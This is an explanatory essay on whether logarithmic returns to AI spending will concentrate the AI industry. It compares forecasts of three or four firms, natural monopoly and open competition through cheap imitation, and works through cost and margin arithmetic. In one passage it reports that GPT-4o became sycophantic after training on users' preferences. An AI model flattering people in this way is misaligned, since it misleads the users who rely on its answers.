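# Logarithmic Returns to AI Investment and the Consolidation of the AI Industry

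## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

If returns to AI investment are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in spending on a model adds the same amount to its ability. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both describe their field this way. Under this pattern, the cost of building the best models rises steeply, but people who accept it disagree about how it will affect the industry. Some expect a few very large firms to dominate the industry, some expect cheap imitators to keep it open, and some doubt that the spending will earn its money back.

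The best-known statement of the idea is in *Three Observations* (2025), a short essay by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly "the log of the resources" that go into training and running it, and that a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Finally, he described the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence as "super-exponential", which means that each equal step in intelligence multiplies the value by a larger factor than the step before. From this Altman concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

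He thought AI might turn out like the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy and whose makers most people never think about. He did not conclude that few firms would survive.

### The resources

The resources Altman means are mainly training compute, data and inference compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) gives rough totals for three generations of OpenAI's models: 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Each model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

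Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a very large body of text and other data. This simple task teaches the model a great deal because, as Ord notes, people can put almost any problem into text. The breadth of the data matters as well as its quantity. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, recalled in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Models began to generalise once developers trained them on a wide range of data from the internet.

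Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, in a virtual environment that checks the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that because of RL, progress now depends less on how much human writing a company holds than on how many good environments its engineers can build. Amodei reports that RL yields the same log-linear gains as pre-training on a wide variety of tasks.

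Inference is running a finished model. A developer pays for training once per model, however many people use it, whereas every request adds an inference cost. Inference belongs on Altman's list of things that raise intelligence because a model can get further on a problem if it works longer or if many copies work together. Altman gave an extreme example in an October 2026 interview, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu published as *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). He said OpenAI had put about $10 million of compute into one proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and several hundred million dollars' worth into its mathematical research as a whole.

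### How a logarithm behaves

Suppose that every tenfold rise in spending adds 10 points on some scale of capability. A firm that goes from $100 million to $1 billion lays out an extra $0.9 billion for its 10 points. The next 10 points take it from $1 billion to $10 billion, an extra $9 billion. In symbols,

K = a ln S

where K is capability, S is spending, ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant that sets how many points a given multiplication of spending buys. In the example a is about 4.34, because 4.34 × ln 10 comes to 10. The marginal return, meaning the capability that one more dollar buys, is the derivative of this formula, a/S. It shrinks in exact proportion to the spending already made.

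| Total spending | Points above the $100 million model | Extra spending for the latest 10 points | Cost of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | – | about $23 million |
| $1 billion | 10 | $0.9 billion | about $230 million |
| $10 billion | 20 | $9 billion | about $2.3 billion |
| $100 billion | 30 | $90 billion | about $23 billion |

The gap between two firms is a ln(S₁/S₂), so only the ratio of their budgets matters. A firm with a tenth of its rival's budget trails by 10 points whether the rival spends $1 billion or $100 billion. But the rival spends $0.9 billion more than the smaller firm in the first case and $90 billion more in the second. Much of the argument about consolidation is over whether it matters more that the lead stays the same or that very few companies can afford the extra $90 billion.

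Methods improve as budgets grow. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a given capability needs, enters the formula as a multiplier on spending: K = a ln(ES), where E is efficiency. Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the compute in large training runs had been growing fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed to about a third each year. Together these multiply "effective compute" by 12 a year. On the example's scale, that is a gain of about 11 points, nearly 5 of them from better methods. Ord cautions that a higher E does not change the shape of the curve. The next 10 points still cost ten times what the last 10 did, though the starting cost is lower.

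Amodei has applied the same arithmetic to his own industry, using the example of a firm that buys $100 billion of compute a year and gives half of it to training. Raising that share to 70 per cent would cost $20 billion and allow a training run 1.4 times as large, which is worth about 1.5 points on the example's scale. Amodei thought the firm might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers. His figures are deliberately simplified, but they show why logarithmic returns need not lead a company to spend everything it has on training.

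### The falling price

Altman's claim about price concerns the cost of using AI, not of training it. His evidence is that the price per token fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold annual fall would give a factor of only about 32 over a year and a half, so prices in his example fell much faster than the rate he claims, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a yearly rate. Goldstein and Salib give another example from 2025, when OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the text a user sends in) for its model o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor.

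A token is also a poor unit of work. A model that reasons at length, or a team of AI agents, can use many times more tokens on one task than a chatbot uses for a short reply, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls. By June 2026 Altman himself was calling token costs "a huge issue" (Morales, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*). He also dislikes the token as a unit. Huxiu reports that OpenAI had planned to charge for its next model by the task, but customers objected. They preferred to pay by the token, even when padded answers made that more expensive, because they distrusted a price when they couldn't see how it was calculated.

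When the price of a given level of AI capability falls fast, a developer can maintain its revenue only if use grows quickly enough to make up for the lower price, as Altman expects, or if it keeps training better models.

### Points of what?

The example above assumed a scale with equal steps, as do Altman's claims about resources and value. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified that assumption. An IQ score gives a person's place relative to a reference group, and since the scale has no true zero, someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock draws a comparison with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If intelligence can only be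 ranked in this way, "linearly increasing intelligence" has no definite meaning.

Elon Musk believes that ten times the compute doubles a model's intelligence, a rule that the bank Morgan Stanley repeated to investors, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026*. Musk's rule is a power law and Altman's is logarithmic, but both could describe the same models if the two men are measuring intelligence on different scales.

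Still, the objection weakens Altman's two claims separately more than it weakens them combined. Changing the scale used to measure intelligence changes the curve from spending to intelligence, but it also changes the curve from intelligence to value in the opposite direction. The relation between dollars spent and dollars earned, which decides whether an investment pays, stays the same. Another of Brock's points does apply to the combined claim, that economic value depends on what buyers want and can change while the model stays the same.

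### From spending to the number of firms

Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, took up Altman's formula in Patel's *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*. He reasoned that if intelligence is the log of compute, then whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner, by which he meant the companies that run the largest data centres. But he said he saw no winner-take-all market in the models themselves, partly because open-source alternatives would hold the closed ones in check. Both predictions can be right, because a formula for capability does not determine the number of firms. Four links connect the formula to the number of firms, and each of them can fail.

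An AI firm has to turn its money into compute. Normally it can buy what it needs, but chips and electricity can run short. When Patel asked why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of compute for 2027, Amodei answered in part that the world could not produce that much. Lichtenberg reports that Morgan Stanley projected that the United States would fall 9 to 18 gigawatts short of the power it needs through 2028. In a shortage, extra money may do more to raise prices than to add compute, and a firm with its own supply has an advantage that the formula leaves out.

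The logarithm describes the step where compute becomes capability. The measured curve might be flatter or steeper than Altman's rule, or useful data might run out. A better way of learning might also let a poorer firm overtake a richer one. Ord takes that last possibility seriously, since the human mind reaches general intelligence without an entire internet of data.

The gain in capability then has to bring in revenue. In the worked example, each 10-point step costs ten times as much as the one before, so the steps keep paying for themselves only if the extra revenue also grows about tenfold each time. Super-exponential growth in value would eventually produce that increase. The developer must also keep that revenue. Patel pressed Amodei on this point, arguing that a lab's margin is limited by how good the alternative is, and that a lab that stopped training new models might make a profit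 for two months before its margins disappeared.

Finally, revenue and cost determine how many firms a market can support, since each firm has to recover its costs. Expensive training lowers that number and a large market raises it. The extreme case is natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib stress that the cost of training matters only relative to demand, so a $1 billion model need not shut out rivals if the market is worth many times that. Buyers also affect the number of firms. Nadella learned from selling to corporations that they want several suppliers, and he expects them to want the same of AI.

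Amodei expects the industry to settle at three or perhaps four firms, as cloud computing has, because entry takes a lot of capital and expertise. Goldstein and Salib expect it to stay open, because a follower can nearly match the best model some months later for a small fraction of the cost. Ord doubts that the returns justify the spending, since exponentially growing costs for steady gains are normally a sign that a method scales badly, though he allows that revenue may grow much faster than measured ability.

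## The case that the market narrows to a few large firms

Amodei argues that logarithmic returns to AI investment lead to an industry of three or four profitable firms. He made this argument in his interview with Patel, using round numbers that he called stylised and that are not Anthropic's accounts. Other writers expect even fewer firms, some because of the cost of the next data centres and others because they think AI has the economics of a railway or a social network.

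### How a firm divides its compute

An AI company uses its compute either to train new models or to serve customers with existing ones. Amodei argued that a company that put all of it into training would have no revenue, and so could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. A company that only served customers would lose them once rivals' models overtook its own. Every firm therefore does some of each, and because returns are logarithmic, it will not spend as little as 5 per cent or as much as 95 per cent of its compute on training. The exact share depends on what a better model is worth to buyers.

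Amodei gave the example of a firm that buys $100 billion of compute a year and uses half of it for training. The other half serves customers, who pay $150 billion, so the firm makes a profit of $50 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is $100 billion out of $150 billion, or 67 per cent.

Amodei's condition for profit is that the share of compute a firm spends on training stays below its gross margin. The arithmetic bears him out. If C is the compute bill, t the share spent on training and m the gross margin, then revenue is

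(1 − t)C / (1 − m)

which is larger than C only when t is smaller than m. A firm that spends half its compute on training needs a margin above 50 per cent, and more than that once it has paid its staff. Nothing in the logarithm guarantees a margin that high.

A firm also cannot set the split between research and serving customers exactly. Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so the firm buys its compute before it knows how many customers it will have. If fewer come than it expected, the spare chips go to research and the firm loses money while training better models. If more come, serving them takes chips away from research and the firm makes a profit. Amodei therefore sees a profit mainly as a sign that a company underestimated demand.

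Buying too much compute can bankrupt an AI company. Anthropic's revenue reached about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring it to about $1 trillion. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed to the same danger in its filing, because the company has fixed commitments to cloud providers while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put those commitments at roughly $800 billion.

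The risk of misjudging AI demand is a reason to expect the market to narrow to a few firms, although Amodei did not make this argument. A company with a large search or retail business can survive a bad guess, while one that depends on AI revenue may not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to the even split in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He argued that a company could buy twice as much compute, use three quarters of it for research and cover the loss by raising capital. Safe Superintelligence, a research company, has raised money without a product. Mowshowitz conceded that in practice a lab needs customers to convince investors. He also thought that diminishing returns would hardly matter if the models became as good as Amodei predicts, because a company could find profitable work for another genius.

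Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion, and Patel objected that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. On the scale from the worked example, the bigger spender would lead by about 5 points. How much that lead matters depends on how many customers would switch to a slightly better model. If most would, each firm has to match its rivals' budgets, and the half-and-half split no longer holds.

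### Each model pays while the company loses money

Patel also pointed out that three leading firms already existed and none was making a profit. Amodei answered with a second set of stylised numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. But that year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, which brings its total spending to $11 billion and leaves it with a $7 billion loss for the year.

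Suppose the next model does ten times as well and brings in $40 billion at a running cost of $10 billion. The company loses $70 billion if the model's successor costs $100 billion to train, but makes $20 billion if training costs stay at $10 billion. The losses come from the growth in training budgets, and Amodei expects that growth to slow. The industry's compute has been growing about threefold a year, he said, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by 10 to 20 per cent, so the size of the economy must eventually limit compute.

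Patel replied that the cost of the next model should count in a lab's accounts, since a lab that stops training soon loses its margins. He added that even if budgets stopped growing, a lab would have to keep making algorithmic progress forever to maintain its margins. Amodei disagreed, arguing that high entry costs can protect profits in a settled industry.

Logarithmic returns weaken that reply, because a follower that keeps increasing its spending can narrow the gap with a leader that stops. If spending levelled off, the losses would end, but the cost of entry would also stop rising. Incumbents would then have to rely on their expertise and existing customers.

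In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI tested the claim that each model pays for itself. They used press reports to estimate what OpenAI earned and spent while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. They counted all of OpenAI's products together because no separate figures exist for a single model. Revenue was about $6 billion and the compute to serve users cost about $4 billion, for a gross margin of roughly 30 per cent. The remaining $2 billion did not cover the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base GPT-5 model within three months.

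That choice of four months is a convention, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, because research for one model also helps the next. Their margin also includes the cost of serving free users. They cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on serving paying users and about $4 billion on free ones, against revenue of $13.1 billion. On those figures the margin on paying users alone was about 66 per cent, close to Amodei's 67, so his number is believable for paying customers. The short life of a model is a harder problem for his argument, because the $2 billion gain in the stylised accounts depends on a full year of sales.

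### Why margins would stay above zero

If three or four firms sold identical models and competed on price, each would undercut the others until the price barely covered the cost of serving a customer. None of them could then pay for training. Amodei appealed instead to the Cournot equilibrium, in which a small number of firms each decide how much to produce and the price settles above cost.

Suppose N identical firms sell the same product, each at a constant cost c per unit. Each chooses its output on the assumption that the others will keep theirs fixed. Selling one more unit brings in the price P but also slightly lowers the price on everything the firm already sells, and the firm stops expanding when the two effects leave it with exactly c. Rearranging that condition gives

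(P − c) / P = 1 / (Ne)

The left side is the gross margin, and e on the right is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. When e is 2, a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by about 2 per cent. With three firms, a margin of 67 per cent requires an elasticity of 0.5, so buyers would have to be quite insensitive to price.

The table applies the formula to Amodei's example. It starts with three firms that each have $150 billion in revenue and spend $50 billion on training, then adds a fourth that also spends $50 billion on training.

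| Elasticity of demand | Margin with three firms | Yearly profit of each | Margin with four firms | Yearly profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | $50 billion | 50% | –$4 billion |
| 1 | 33% | $0 | 25% | –$22 billion |
| 2 | 17% | –$25 billion | 12.5% | –$35 billion |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the result is very close to "three, maybe four". Three firms do very well, but if a fourth enters, none of the four makes a profit. Amodei himself described this deterrent, saying that someone with $100 billion to spend would be betting that they could match the incumbents' skill, and that success would lower margins for everyone. At an elasticity of 1, the three firms only break even, and at 2, they would lose money until one left.

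Margins therefore depend heavily on how price-sensitive AI's customers are, and Altman and Amodei do not quite agree about that. Altman expects lower prices to bring much more use. If use grows at least in proportion as prices fall, the elasticity is 1 or more, and three Cournot firms would have margins of at most 33 per cent. The rise in use that Altman observed also came from better models and from people discovering AI, so it overstates the response to price alone. Still, nothing suggests that customers as a whole care so little about price that Amodei's margin would hold.

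Product differences could preserve the margin, because a seller can charge more than the formula allows if customers can't easily replace its model with another firm's. Amodei argues that such differences already exist, since Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different kinds of coding, have different styles, and differ from each other more than cloud services do. Usage data from OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, is evidence against him. *The Intelligence Consolidation* (2025), by the blogger tmychow, found that a model stayed among OpenRouter's five most used for a little over six weeks on average, with a median of three weeks. Large companies with long contracts are probably more loyal than these developers, who chose a service that makes switching easy, but the figures show that at least some buyers regard the models as close substitutes.

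Cournot's assumption about how firms compete also needs checking. It suits an industry in which firms commit to a capacity in advance and then sell all of it. AI companies that reserve data centres years ahead look much like that while compute is scarce, but if they ever have compute to spare, they will again be tempted to cut prices. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra saw something close to a price war in 2024, and their paper *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) cited observers who thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

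Amodei's comparison with cloud computing also has a weakness. He attributes cloud's three or four big providers to the capital and expertise that the business requires. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds other causes. Changing providers means rewriting software and hiring people who know the new system, and some businesses said that even a 20 per cent discount would not justify the work. Providers have also charged customers for taking their data out. A developer who calls a model over the internet can usually switch much more easily, so AI could be as expensive to enter as cloud computing without locking in customers in the same way. Narechania and Sitaraman put a typical cloud margin at about 30 per cent, close to the third of revenue that Amodei's stylised firm keeps after training, although the two figures may not count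 the same costs.

Amodei has an interest in his forecast. He runs one of the firms he expects to survive, and Anthropic filed to sell shares eight months after the interview. An industry of three firms with healthy margins appeals to investors and attracts less attention from competition authorities than an industry of one. He joked in the interview that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly". The company's accounts give his forecast some support. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, though its growth slowed in the third quarter. Amodei's position matters less than three features of his case that anyone can check: the round numbers, the unexplained elasticity and the comparison with cloud.

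### The bill for 2028

*The Intelligence Consolidation* argues, without a theory of pricing, that the market will narrow to a few firms. Writing for investors, tmychow asked why venture capital funds such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had each backed five or more AI labs, and tried to estimate what a leading model would cost in 2028.

By tmychow's estimate, effective compute grew 100-fold in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with better methods and more hardware each contributing a factor of 10. Keeping up that pace until 2028 would take another 30-fold increase in hardware, to about 300 times what GPT-4 used. GPT-4 cost around $63 million to train, so the 2028 model would cost about $19 billion.

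The developer also needs a data centre large enough for the training run. A three-month run occupies a sixteenth of a data centre's four-year life, so the building and its chips would cost about 16 times as much as the run, or $304 billion. A check against a data centre that Musk's xAI built in Atlanta suggested that the multiple might be half as large, which gives $152 billion. tmychow calculated that even the lower figure would take all of Microsoft's cash and a full year of its free cash flow. The higher figure would take its cash and four years of free cash flow, or all that it could reasonably borrow.

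The estimate is rough, and it leaves out the company's other uses for the data centre. The same chips can serve customers after a training run, which is the source of revenue in Amodei's example. The $152–304 billion is better understood as the amount a firm must be able to finance than as the price of one model.

Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Those budgets cover warehouses and other things as well as AI, but two companies were already planning to spend more than the lower estimate two years before tmychow's date. The sums that looked prohibitive in 2025 now look possible for several of the largest technology companies, and impossible for almost everyone else.

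In chip manufacturing, which tmychow cites as a precedent, the cost of an advanced factory has risen about a thousandfold since the early 1970s. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make 130-nanometre chips, but in 2020 only three could make 7-nanometre chips. Since then, tmychow counted only Taiwan's TSMC at the leading edge, while Narechania and Sitaraman also counted Samsung. The market for personal computer processors became concentrated too. Intel had 80 to 90 per cent of it within ten years of IBM choosing its chips, and its rival AMD recovered properly only after a decade of mistakes by Intel.

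These cases show that rising costs can shrink an industry from dozens of firms to one or two. They are a less clear guide to AI, because an older factory cannot make newer chips, while a model trained cheaply a few months later can do much of what the leading model did. The argument from imitation is about how far this difference keeps the market open.

tmychow doesn't expect specialisation to save the smaller labs. Trading firms can live side by side because each guards its own secrets, often with employment contracts that keep departing staff out of the business for years. California does not enforce such contracts, and AI researchers move between labs and take ideas with them. Better performance has mostly come from more compute, which improves a model at everything at once, so a lab that concentrates on law or finance may find that a bigger general model has overtaken it there too.

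The forecast depends on whether scaling continues. If models stop improving, open-source versions will catch up and the money will go to whoever has the most popular products, probably a single consumer company, as happened with web search. If progress slows and depends on research ideas, labs can settle into separate niches, leaving an oligopoly of specialists. The market narrows to a few large labs only if capability keeps rising with compute until AI matches people at most work, and each gain is worth more than the last. tmychow would not bet against that scenario. The essay also considers superintelligence, where even interchangeable labs might earn enormous sums if property rights still worked as they do now.

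### Whether the market tips towards one or two firms

Some economists and lawyers go further and think that AI may be a natural monopoly. The formal definition, as Goldstein and Salib give it, is a subadditive cost function: for any quantity Q that two firms might divide into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

AI seems to meet this definition easily. If training a model costs F and each use costs c, one firm spends F + cQ to serve a market of Q uses, while two firms that train equally good models spend 2F + cQ between them. In Amodei's example, three firms each spend $50 billion a year on training, so $100 billion of the annual total is duplicated spending.

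By this test, though, almost anything with a large development cost is a natural monopoly, including video games. Yet many firms make video games, because players want different ones. A merger could save a lot of money by avoiding duplication, but logarithmic returns limit how much it could improve the model. If the three firms pooled their $150 billion and trained one model, they would gain only about 5 points on the example scale over what each could do alone.

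Narechania and Sitaraman, both law professors, think the market will nevertheless narrow. Training is so expensive that few companies can attempt it. Answering a query costs little by comparison, although the total for millions of queries is large. They also describe a feedback loop in which the first company to reach the market uses data from its users to improve its model, which attracts more users. They conclude that in some fields, and perhaps many, "only one or a few foundation models" are likely to emerge for each class of application, such as text or images. (A foundation model is a large general model that developers can adapt to many uses.) Control of the model would then give a company power over everyone who builds on it.

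The feedback loop is the least established part of this argument. Narechania and Sitaraman expected it to be especially strong in systems that use reinforcement learning, because those systems can learn from the results of their work. Goldstein and Salib expect the opposite, since engineers can build practice environments without any users. Both views have some support. A coding tool with millions of users gives its maker examples of failure that no engineer would have thought of, but a rival can create many exercises for itself. Korinek and Vipra accept that user data helps but do not consider it the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a firm that is behind can benefit more from extra data than the leader if each new batch adds less than the one before. Logarithmic returns to data would meet that condition.

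Korinek and Vipra worry about rising costs. Each generation of models costs more to train, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. They suggest that this helped bring about the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over much of the staff or technology of three start-ups, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. But the market is also growing, and they do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than training costs.

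Early evidence on whether the market would narrow was mixed. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, received 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. But by November 2024, 16 labs had models that scored above the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes, and the best model was expected to beat the second-best in only about 55 per cent of comparisons. xAI entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could still enter the market.

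Korinek and Vipra are not much reassured by this, because online platforms went through a similar period. Many companies competed fiercely and lost money for years until most gave up, and the survivors then raised their profits. Habit helped to protect the winners, and it could do the same in AI. People used to one chatbot may not try another, even though leaving it, unlike leaving a social network, would not cut them off from friends. This applies more to consumers than to the developers in tmychow's figures, so the market could end up with one dominant consumer chatbot and several suppliers to business.

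What Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop would take the industry furthest from Amodei's three or four firms. Labs use their models to write code and do research. If the best model helps its owner build the next one faster, the leader pulls away, provided that further progress does not become harder at the same rate. Amodei allowed that models able to build other models might upset his equilibrium, but he thought the ability would spread through the economy and leave no company with an advantage. Mowshowitz, in his commentary on the interview, would not rule out a monopoly because, he wrote, a lab six months behind used to be one generation behind and is now three.

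Anthropic's own plans fit poorly with a stable group of three or four firms. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of its business in its filing, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the formula K = a ln(ES), a higher capability K would then raise the efficiency E. If two firms had equal budgets, the one that started ahead would get more from every dollar, and its lead could grow.

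## The case that cheap imitation keeps the market open

Goldstein and Salib accept that better models need steeply rising amounts of compute. They conclude from this that no company will be able to charge high prices for long, because a rival that spends far less ends up only slightly behind the leader. Their essay, in *Minnesota Law Review Headnotes*, replies to writers such as Narechania and Sitaraman, who warned of monopoly before the shift to reinforcement learning and the arrival of cheap Chinese models. The idea is older than their essay. A contributor to Times Higher Education's *Moats are still shallow* recalled a leaked 2023 Google memo whose author wrote, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", meaning no lasting protection against competitors.

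### Why a follower ends up close behind

Part of the argument rests on how slowly performance rises with compute. Goldstein and Salib describe the relationship as a power law and say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If a doubling takes 1,000 times the compute, performance rises as compute to the power 0.1, and a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute gets 79 per cent of the leader's performance. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the same firm trails by 10 points.

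The rest of the argument concerns methods. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months, which is about the same rate as the one Ord cited. The cost of matching a model that took S dollars to train is therefore, t months later,

S × 2^(−t/8)

The table applies this to a $1 billion model, and also shows how a newcomer with only $100 million would do.

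| Months after the $1 billion model | Cost of matching it | A new $100 million model compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 points behind |
| 6 | $595 million | 7.7 points behind |
| 16 | $250 million | 4 points behind |
| 24 | $125 million | 1 point behind |
| 36 | $44 million | 3.5 points ahead |

Goldstein and Salib write that it is cheap to train a model that matches the world's best six months later. At the rate of progress they use, training it would still cost about 60 per cent as much as training the original. So a follower that wants to move quickly and cheaply has to accept a weaker model or find another way to save money.

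Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its much stronger V3 for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib at one point describe this as a tenth of GPT-4's cost a year later, but their figures imply a twentieth, and the gap was closer to 21 months. At the average rate of progress, with costs halving every eight months, $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million in that time, so something else must explain the rest of the drop. DeepSeek may have had unusually good engineers, left important costs out of its figure, or learned from other labs' models.

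The leader can use better methods too, so they do not bring a follower closer to the newest model, but they do make last year's capability cheap. Goldstein and Salib therefore argue that the leader has pricing power only over work that its latest model can do and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot. How much that work is worth depends on the buyers.

### The railway comparison

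Railways are the standard example of natural monopoly, because laying track costs a great deal and running one more train costs little. Goldstein and Salib imagine that the cost of laying track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months. A few years after the first company built its line, a competitor could have built another for much less and competed on price. The second line would have wasted some money, since the first could have carried all the traffic, but the waste would have halved every eight months, and even a slightly better service would have justified it.

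The railway comparison works for a fixed level of capability. Once a model can summarise a contract well enough, later and cheaper models can do the same job, just as a second line can serve the same two towns. But a railway's towns stay where they are, while the leading labs keep adding capabilities. By the time a copy is cheap, the best-paying customers may have moved to tasks that only the leader's models can do. Distance hinders followers in AI less than it hindered railway companies, because a lab in Beijing can sell to a customer in Ohio without laying track.

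The comparison also leaves out how the first railway would respond. Having already paid for its track, it could cut fares almost to the cost of running the trains, and an investor who expected this would hesitate to build a second line. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this problem in their example of two ping-pong ball factories, where a price war prevents both owners from recovering the cost of their buildings. A follower that spends $125 million on a model faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

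Some followers have reasons other than profit to pay for model development. Thompson (2026) suggested in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, that China gains from free models because they make its robots and other manufactured goods more useful and weaken American labs. A country with these motives does not need its model developers to earn much.

Steel may be a better comparison than railways. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach describes the small electric mills that entered the industry in the mid-1960s with a fifth to a seventh of the capital a traditional plant needed. They began with rebar, the cheapest and lowest-quality product. U.S. Steel and its peers gave up rebar and concentrated on products with better margins, which raised their average profits for a while. The small mills then moved into those products too. Dubach's argument requires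 a follower to improve faster than the leader finds new and more valuable things to sell, but the follower doesn't have to match the leader at once.

### Training costs and the size of the market

Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training does not keep competitors out if $6 billion of costs brings in over $10 billion. They take $1 billion as a plausible cost for training GPT-5 and about $5 billion as the cost of serving ChatGPT's more than 900 million users, while OpenAI expected to earn more than $13 billion in 2025.

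The $1 billion pays for only one model, though, and a lab has many other costs. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's research and development spending at about $5 billion in the four months before GPT-5. According to The State of AI, which drew on accounts leaked to the Financial Times, OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib concede in a footnote that the leading companies lose a lot of money and, much like Amodei, attribute the losses to spending on research and growth. A newcomer that wants to stay at the frontier has to spend on those too.

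Their ratio is still somewhat persuasive, because the market has grown too. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, reported that Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by July 2026. A company that needs $10 billion a year to compete could survive on about a sixth of that.

### Data from users

The feedback loop that Narechania and Sitaraman describe would leave a cheap follower with few users further and further behind. But Goldstein and Salib think that extra user data has diminishing returns and can even do harm. They take OpenAI's 2025 finding that GPT-4o had become sycophantic as a sign that too much training on users' preferences makes a model worse. They allow one exception, that a model learning an electrician's trade might have to watch a person work over video and direct what the person does, but they say it is hard to tell whether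 that person is a customer or a paid teacher.

Thompson disagrees, arguing that the value of user data gives the leading labs a reason to cut prices and win more use. Neither side measures the effect. But the practice environments that Goldstein and Salib consider more important are also expensive. A newcomer needs many skilled engineers to build them, unless it can learn from a model already trained in such environments.

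### The reward for going first

Goldstein and Salib describe one plausible outcome among many, a world in 2045 in which AI companies still compete. The economy has grown by 10 per cent a year to $672 trillion, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion, together about 6 per cent of world output. With margins of around 1 per cent, like those of American grocery stores, each earns $100 billion a year, roughly what Apple or Google can earn now. Most of the gains go to everyone else.

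If cheap imitation keeps the market open, prices barely cover the cost of running the models, so it is hard to see who would pay to train better ones. A company with $100 billion left over each year could afford to train a $100 billion model, but on a logarithmic curve the next gain of the same size would take a $1 trillion model.

Goldstein and Salib draw their answer from Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. As Goldstein and Salib present it, this work shows that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they cannot profit. They suspect that AI is already close to this point. About four firms compete at the frontier and may earn high profits, but followers take those profits away within months, and the leaders have to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib think governments should do nothing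 about market power in AI for now. They particularly oppose treating a lab as a utility, with the state setting its prices and quality, because even experts disagree about which research will succeed and many companies need to be free to bet on different approaches.

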